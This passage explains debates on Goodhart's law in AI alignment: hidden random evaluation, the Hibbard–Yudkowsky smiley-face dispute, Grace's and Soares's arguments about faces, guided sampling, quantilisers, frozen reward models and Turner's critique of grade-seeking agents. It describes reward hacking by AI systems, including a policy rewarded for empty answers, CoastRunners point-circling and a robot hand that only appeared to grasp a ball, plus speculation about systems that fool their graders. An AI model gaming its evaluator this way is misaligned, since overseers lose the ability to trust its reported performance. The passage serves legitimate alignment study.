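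Suppose instead that the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden pool after the model is finished. The developer's best choice is then a model that does well on average over every task that might be in the pool, including tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society is at most

$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde{\pi})$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, $\mu$ gives the tasks' real importance, and $\tilde{\pi}$ gives the developer's beliefs about the pool. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. The method therefore depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows.

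One random task gives a very noisy score. Drawing $k$ tasks divides the variance by about $k$, but if the evaluator reveals them afterwards, the developer learns more about the pool each time. After $t$ rounds the developer has seen $kt$ tasks, and the bound on the loss rises to

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and four per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. With one per round it takes 400.

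The evaluator can counter this by finding gaps in the pool, for example from users' complaints, and filling them. Truong and colleagues simulated the game with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator started with only 90 tasks, covering four of those skills. Without these corrections, the loss grew every round, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With them, the loss rose at first and then declined.

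The theory assumes that each score accurately measures performance on its task. Random selection can discourage a developer from neglecting untested tasks, but it doesn't protect against a model that fools the grader on every task. Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, and new ones take time to prepare. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

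## The dispute over what fooled discriminators show about alignment

People argued about whether a machine could safely learn from a fixed model of human wishes well before these experiments. The argument belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and it began with a proposal to reward machines for making people happy.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

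Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected machines far more intelligent than people within about 100 years. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed shaping what these machines find rewarding. He did not think laws of robotics like Isaac Asimov's could control them, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine might look for loopholes. Under his proposal, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" into more intelligent machines as their innate values.

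The hard-wired recogniser is a frozen evaluator. Hibbard also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values. He himself saw a danger that rewarding average happiness might encourage a machine to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

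In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a drawing from a person. In earlier feedback on the chapter, Hibbard had argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people are.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer would wish. Any network can distinguish a smiley face from a human smile, because the pixels differ. Whether both count as happiness depends on the rule the network has learned, and the training examples may not determine that rule.

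His example has three human smiles labelled positive and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled negative. The machine later encounters 18 new items, including two human smiles, three smiley faces and three galaxies. One rule accepts only the two smiles, and another accepts the smiley faces as well. Both fit the original 15 examples perfectly, and so would any of the $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways of labelling the new items. More computing power does not help the machine choose among them, because the examples do not show which labelling the designer wanted.

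By then Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with a 2004 design in which the machine kept learning to recognise human emotions and was rewarded when people agreed with its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. Hibbard (2006), in an email also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that people classify most things alike, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn that consensus, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a human. He added that he didn't think anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly for ever, and that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article.

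Hibbard's charge of contradiction holds only if the machine's understanding also determines its reward. In the 2001 design, the machine keeps learning about the world while the recogniser that determines its reward stays fixed, so the machine could know that a smiley face is not a happy person and still be rewarded for making a smiley face. In a small example of this, a policy earned rewards from Zhao and colleagues' fixed judge with empty answers such as "Solution".

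Hibbard has a point about smiley faces, since a developer who foresees them can add them to the training data as negatives. Errors that nobody foresees are the harder problem, and evolved images could still fool Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifiers after more than a dozen rounds of such corrections. Later evidence also makes Hibbard's 2004 design look better than Yudkowsky allowed, since updated reward models in Atari games corrected exploits that persisted against frozen ones.

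The rest of the scenario is still an assumption. The machine would have to adopt the recogniser's score as its own goal, gain enough power to pursue that goal to an extreme, and do so before anyone could correct it. Experiments with fooled classifiers provide no evidence about the last two conditions.

### Grace's argument from faces

Deep learning later produced much better recognisers than anyone had in 2006. Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew on this progress in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so a machine that learned them with one component missing might create a terrible world. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong immediately, yet networks trained to imitate faces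 don't usually leave out the nose. If they can learn something so complicated without omitting anything important, they might be able to learn human values too.

Generated faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept from examples. How far the argument extends depends on what counts as "important". Pathak and Dufour's classifiers detected nearly all ordinary StyleGAN2 faces, so the generator omits some details, though people seldom notice. It is unknown whether comparable omissions from a model of human values would be equally harmless. A face generator can also learn from thousands of real photographs, but there is no collection of correct judgements about unfamiliar futures.

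Some critics thought the comparison missed the problem. They said an advanced AI will of course understand human values, and the difficulty is getting it to care about them. Grace's defenders answered that developers need a good model of values early, while they can still use it to set the machine's goals, and that Hibbard had proposed this.

Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings. In 2008 he described the central problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which training data can't fully specify. Progress in learning concepts is directly relevant to that problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether a system trained on a good model of human values would adopt those values.

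### The most face-like image

Nate Soares then led Yudkowsky's institute, which had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had a different objection to the face argument: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that a network can learn what a face is, but if someone asks it for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face.

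Grace's defenders replied that this depends on what "most face-like" means. A GAN's random input usually comes from a normal distribution, whose most probable value is zero in every coordinate. When someone in the discussion gave a version of StyleGAN2 this input, it produced a normal face.

This does not answer Soares, because the most probable input is not the input whose image a discriminator would rate highest. It may not even give the most probable image, since the generator spreads some regions of the input space over many images and squeezes others together. Experiments with images that maximise a classifier's score mostly support him. Nguyen and colleagues found that optimising against an ordinary classifier mostly gives unrecognisable pictures. Robust classifiers are a partial exception.

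The defenders' stronger reply was that people don't make faces by optimising them against a discriminator. They sample from a generator, which produces different kinds of images at about the frequencies it learned in training. Soares's supporters agreed, and said that this is why face generation is a poor model for an AI that makes plans. The most typical essay is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. They need to judge quality reliably enough to pick out an unusually good essay, and an evaluator that works on ordinary essays may fail when it is used to select such a rare one.

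John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, had already questioned how much fooled classifiers reveal about Goodhart's law. An attacker looks for inputs that a model gets wrong, whereas an optimiser looks for inputs that score highly, whether or not the model is wrong about them. An attacker can exploit any imperfect model. Suppose one classifier is 99 per cent accurate, another is 99.9 per cent accurate, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so an attacker who has the second can find the first one's mistakes by looking for disagreements.

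Bukharin and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since their attacker fooled a reward model far more often than a policy trained only for a high score did. How well an evaluator handles an attacker's inputs is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary optimisation will fail. Optimisation can still be unsafe without an attacker. In Gans's three-output example, nothing is looking for errors, yet the optimiser ends up at the worst output.

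John_Maxwell proposed a more direct test. A program receives labelled examples of an unknown function and has to choose an input where it predicts the function is highest. Its penalty is the gap between the function's true maximum and the function's value at the chosen input. The organisers can add noise to the labels or let the program abstain. With no other restriction, the safest choice may be the labelled example with the highest value, so in that respect having more options makes the task easier. To make the test realistic, the organisers can require the program to choose from a region with few labelled examples, just as an AI has to act in circumstances that its training data don't cover.

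### Sampling from a diffusion model

Grace's defenders also argued that diffusion models do not fail in the way Soares described, however much computation they use. Extra refinement steps bring the images closer to the model's learned distribution rather than pushing each one towards maximum "faceness". A planning system could work the same way, combining a model of realistic sequences of events with a discriminator that recognises good ones.

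The difference between sampling and maximising is one of degree once the user steers the model with a classifier. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for image $x$ and $p(y\mid x)$ the classifier's probability that $x$ shows a face. An ideal guided model samples from

$$p_s(x)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $s=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and the result is the model's own distribution of face images, if the classifier is accurate. The formula is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the score $\log p(y\mid x)$ and $\beta=1/s$. As $s$ grows without limit, the guided model approaches the image that the classifier rates highest.

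For example, say the model produces ordinary portraits nearly all the time and a meaningless pattern once in a million images. The classifier gives the portraits a 98 per cent probability of being faces and the pattern 99.99 per cent. With $s=1$, the pattern still appears about once in a million images, and it becomes as common as the portraits only when $s$ reaches about 690. But if the developer uses the classifier's raw score, which is the log odds, instead of the log probability, the pattern becomes as common as the portraits at $s=2.6$. At $s=3$, it makes up 89 per cent of the output. Sampling therefore protects well against the classifier's error when the developer uses the log probability, but hardly at all when the developer uses the log odds.

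The protection also disappears if developers further train the generator to raise a score. Mao and colleagues trained the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3 against a frozen preference predictor, and its images lost quality. The claim that diffusion models avoid the problem therefore holds for ordinary sampling, which is what its proponents mostly had in mind, but not for this kind of training.

They suggested worrying about a different failure. If the generator is much better than the discriminator, a user who asks for a happy person might get an ultra-realistic picture of a skeleton. For a planner, the equivalent is a plan that would work exactly as predicted and have terrible results. Staying close to realistic outputs doesn't prevent this, because the bad output is realistic too.

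Soares's supporters also objected that guidance keeps images typical by giving up some of the score. The loss is small with faces, because they are common in photographs. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to steer towards a good face, but they didn't test this. If the best plans are unlike anything people have done before, a planner limited to typical plans may never find them.

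A quantiliser makes the same trade-off explicit. It draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, such as the plans that people might think of, so no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $q$ is 1 per cent, a disastrous plan that had a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen now has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This limits the damage without anyone having to find the evaluator's errors, but choosing at random from the top 1 per cent is weak optimisation for a hard problem. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so a particular sequence of ten choices could become up to $100^{10}$ times as likely.

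### After the discriminator or the labels stop

One participant in the discussion of Grace's essay predicted that if developers froze a GAN's discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would start to produce weird, inhuman images. The participant had not tested this.

There is good mathematical reason to expect the generator to deteriorate, since its optimum against a fixed discriminator is to produce only the single highest-rated output. That output could still be a normal face, which the generator would repeat endlessly. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that many real faces were local peaks in the scores of a discriminator trained on celebrity faces. For the generator to collapse to an inhuman image, the discriminator must rate some strange image above every real face, and training must be able to reach that image.

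The experiments don't quite test the prediction. Pathak and Dufour's digit generator collapsed once a frozen classifier had enough weight, but their face generators always had a live discriminator as well. A direct test would need few resources compared with most of this research. Researchers could freeze a face discriminator at several points in training, continue training the generator from each point, and show the results to people.

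The same participant extended the prediction to reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how well things will go. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops learning, and the actor can find behaviour that fools it.

In systems that learn from human preferences, the reward model usually corresponds to the discriminator more closely than the critic does. Once the labels run out, the critic can keep learning, but only to predict the scores of a reward model that no longer improves. If the reward model is treated as the discriminator, Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiment tests the prediction quite closely. Freezing the reward model was very damaging in three of the nine games but not in the other six. Any estimate of the damage for a far more capable agent would be an extrapolation.

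### Turner's case against searching for high grades

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents that search for whatever plan a grader rates highest. Any learned grader will overrate some bad plans, so such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's errors, and it will find more of them as it becomes more capable. Turner doubts that anyone can make a grader robust enough to withstand this, so the remedy would be to change what the agent is trying to do.

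Turner illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about how highly his mother would rate his plans, so he would welcome a plan that tricked her into approving. The other cares about working hard, so he has no use for such a plan, even if he often imagines what his mother would think. Turner hopes developers can train agents more like the second child, which use their judgement to choose between plans without trying to get the highest possible rating from it.

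On this view, rewarding a machine when people smile need not make it want smiles. The reward strengthens whatever led to the action, so the machine could end up with several motives, each tied to the situations where that motive was useful. Turner considers it speculative to predict that the machine would paralyse people's faces into smiles, because the prediction assumes a single, very literal goal. One reply is that the scenario never depended on a literal goal, and that training could also produce a stranger aim, loosely related to smiling, that people would like no better.

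Even if the agent's motives change, training still depends on the evaluator. Most of the policies in the experiments simply produced text or moved a robot arm, and the training algorithm strengthened whatever scored well. They were not searching for high grades in Turner's sense. An agent that starts out caring about the right thing could pick up bad habits in the same way. Turner's argument does suggest one protection, since training can only reinforce behaviour the agent tries, and an agent with no wish to fool its evaluator might try fewer exploits. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

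The second child also has to choose between plans using fallible judgement. If he considers thousands of plans and picks the one that seems best, he will tend to pick one he has overestimated, as with the noisy estimates in Arbital's example. Turner's side can reply that someone who cares about the outcome has a reason to distrust a plan that looks too good and to check it or stop searching, whereas best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample without any such check.

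The argument against grade-seeking agents is well supported when the search is strong and the grader is fixed. The alternative is more speculative because it requires a way to give an agent stable values of the right kind, and most of the evidence so far that such values are possible comes from humans. People often avoid deceiving themselves, but they consider far fewer plans than a powerful AI might.

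### Whether Goodhart's law needs a static objective

Another proposed solution is to make the evaluator adapt. Supporters argue that Goodhart's law only really applies to a static objective. If the objective is the outcome of a game against other agents that constantly supply new adversarial examples, they say, the model has to learn something general. They say this is why methods for supervising very capable AI should involve several agents, as in debate, where two systems argue and a judge decides between them.

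The claim is wrong as a general statement. A fixed objective can produce good or bad behaviour, depending on how closely it matches what the designers want. Training a policy to maximise the score in Breakout produces skilful play, because the game offers few ways to score without playing well. But in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, OpenAI's policy earned a high score by circling to collect the same three power-ups and never finished the race.

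Adaptation does not guarantee safety either. In the cobra story, the breeders adapted to the bounty, and this made the measure unreliable. Self-play in chess supports the supporters' case better, since each improvement in one player exposes weaknesses in the other. But the rules that decide who has won never change, and winning is exactly what the designers want.

A narrower version of the claim has good support. If an evaluator keeps receiving correct information about the model's latest outputs, errors that would persist in a frozen evaluator can be temporary, as they were in the Atari, robot and language-model comparisons. Critics of the broad claim point out that adapting the evaluator only shifts the reliance on a proxy to whoever judges the adversarial examples or decides who won the debate. MetricGAN's scoring network, for example, kept learning, but only to imitate PESQ, which has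 its own blind spots.

Supporters also acknowledge that such games are unstable, because one side tends to dominate. They compare this with predators that eat too much of their prey, then become rarer, which gives the prey time to recover. They suggest that training needs a similar check, such as the chord-generating system's rule for pausing the discriminator's updates.

Leo Gao, the first author of the 2022 study of reward models, has drawn the same contrast between his experiments and GANs. His reward models learned only from the original policy's responses, whereas a GAN's discriminator constantly receives new data. He expects repeated updates to reduce overoptimisation, mainly through the $\beta$ term, and considers mode collapse largely unrelated to it. The algebra supports his view of mode collapse, and the results of Wolf and colleagues' four rounds partly support his expectation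 about updates. Gao also thinks his simulation probably underestimates the problem, so his curves are probably not a worst case.

Some of Grace's defenders call the frozen discriminator a straw man. They say developers can retrain the evaluator as the planner improves, and can test both in a sealed simulation before the system acts in the real world. They are also encouraged that very accurate image classifiers appeared years before realistic image generators. If the same holds for plans, recognising a bad one may be easier than producing a good one.

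That history concerns accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the same classifiers were easy to fool. Retraining also depends on people being able to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Soares's supporters argue that even a huge number of perfectly careful human labellers would not be enough, because a capable system could produce something that looks good to everyone who inspects it but isn't. The robot hand that was trained on human feedback and only seemed to grasp a ball did this on a small scale. A simulation would help only if the system behaved the same way inside it as outside, and the people examining the results could see what had gone wrong.
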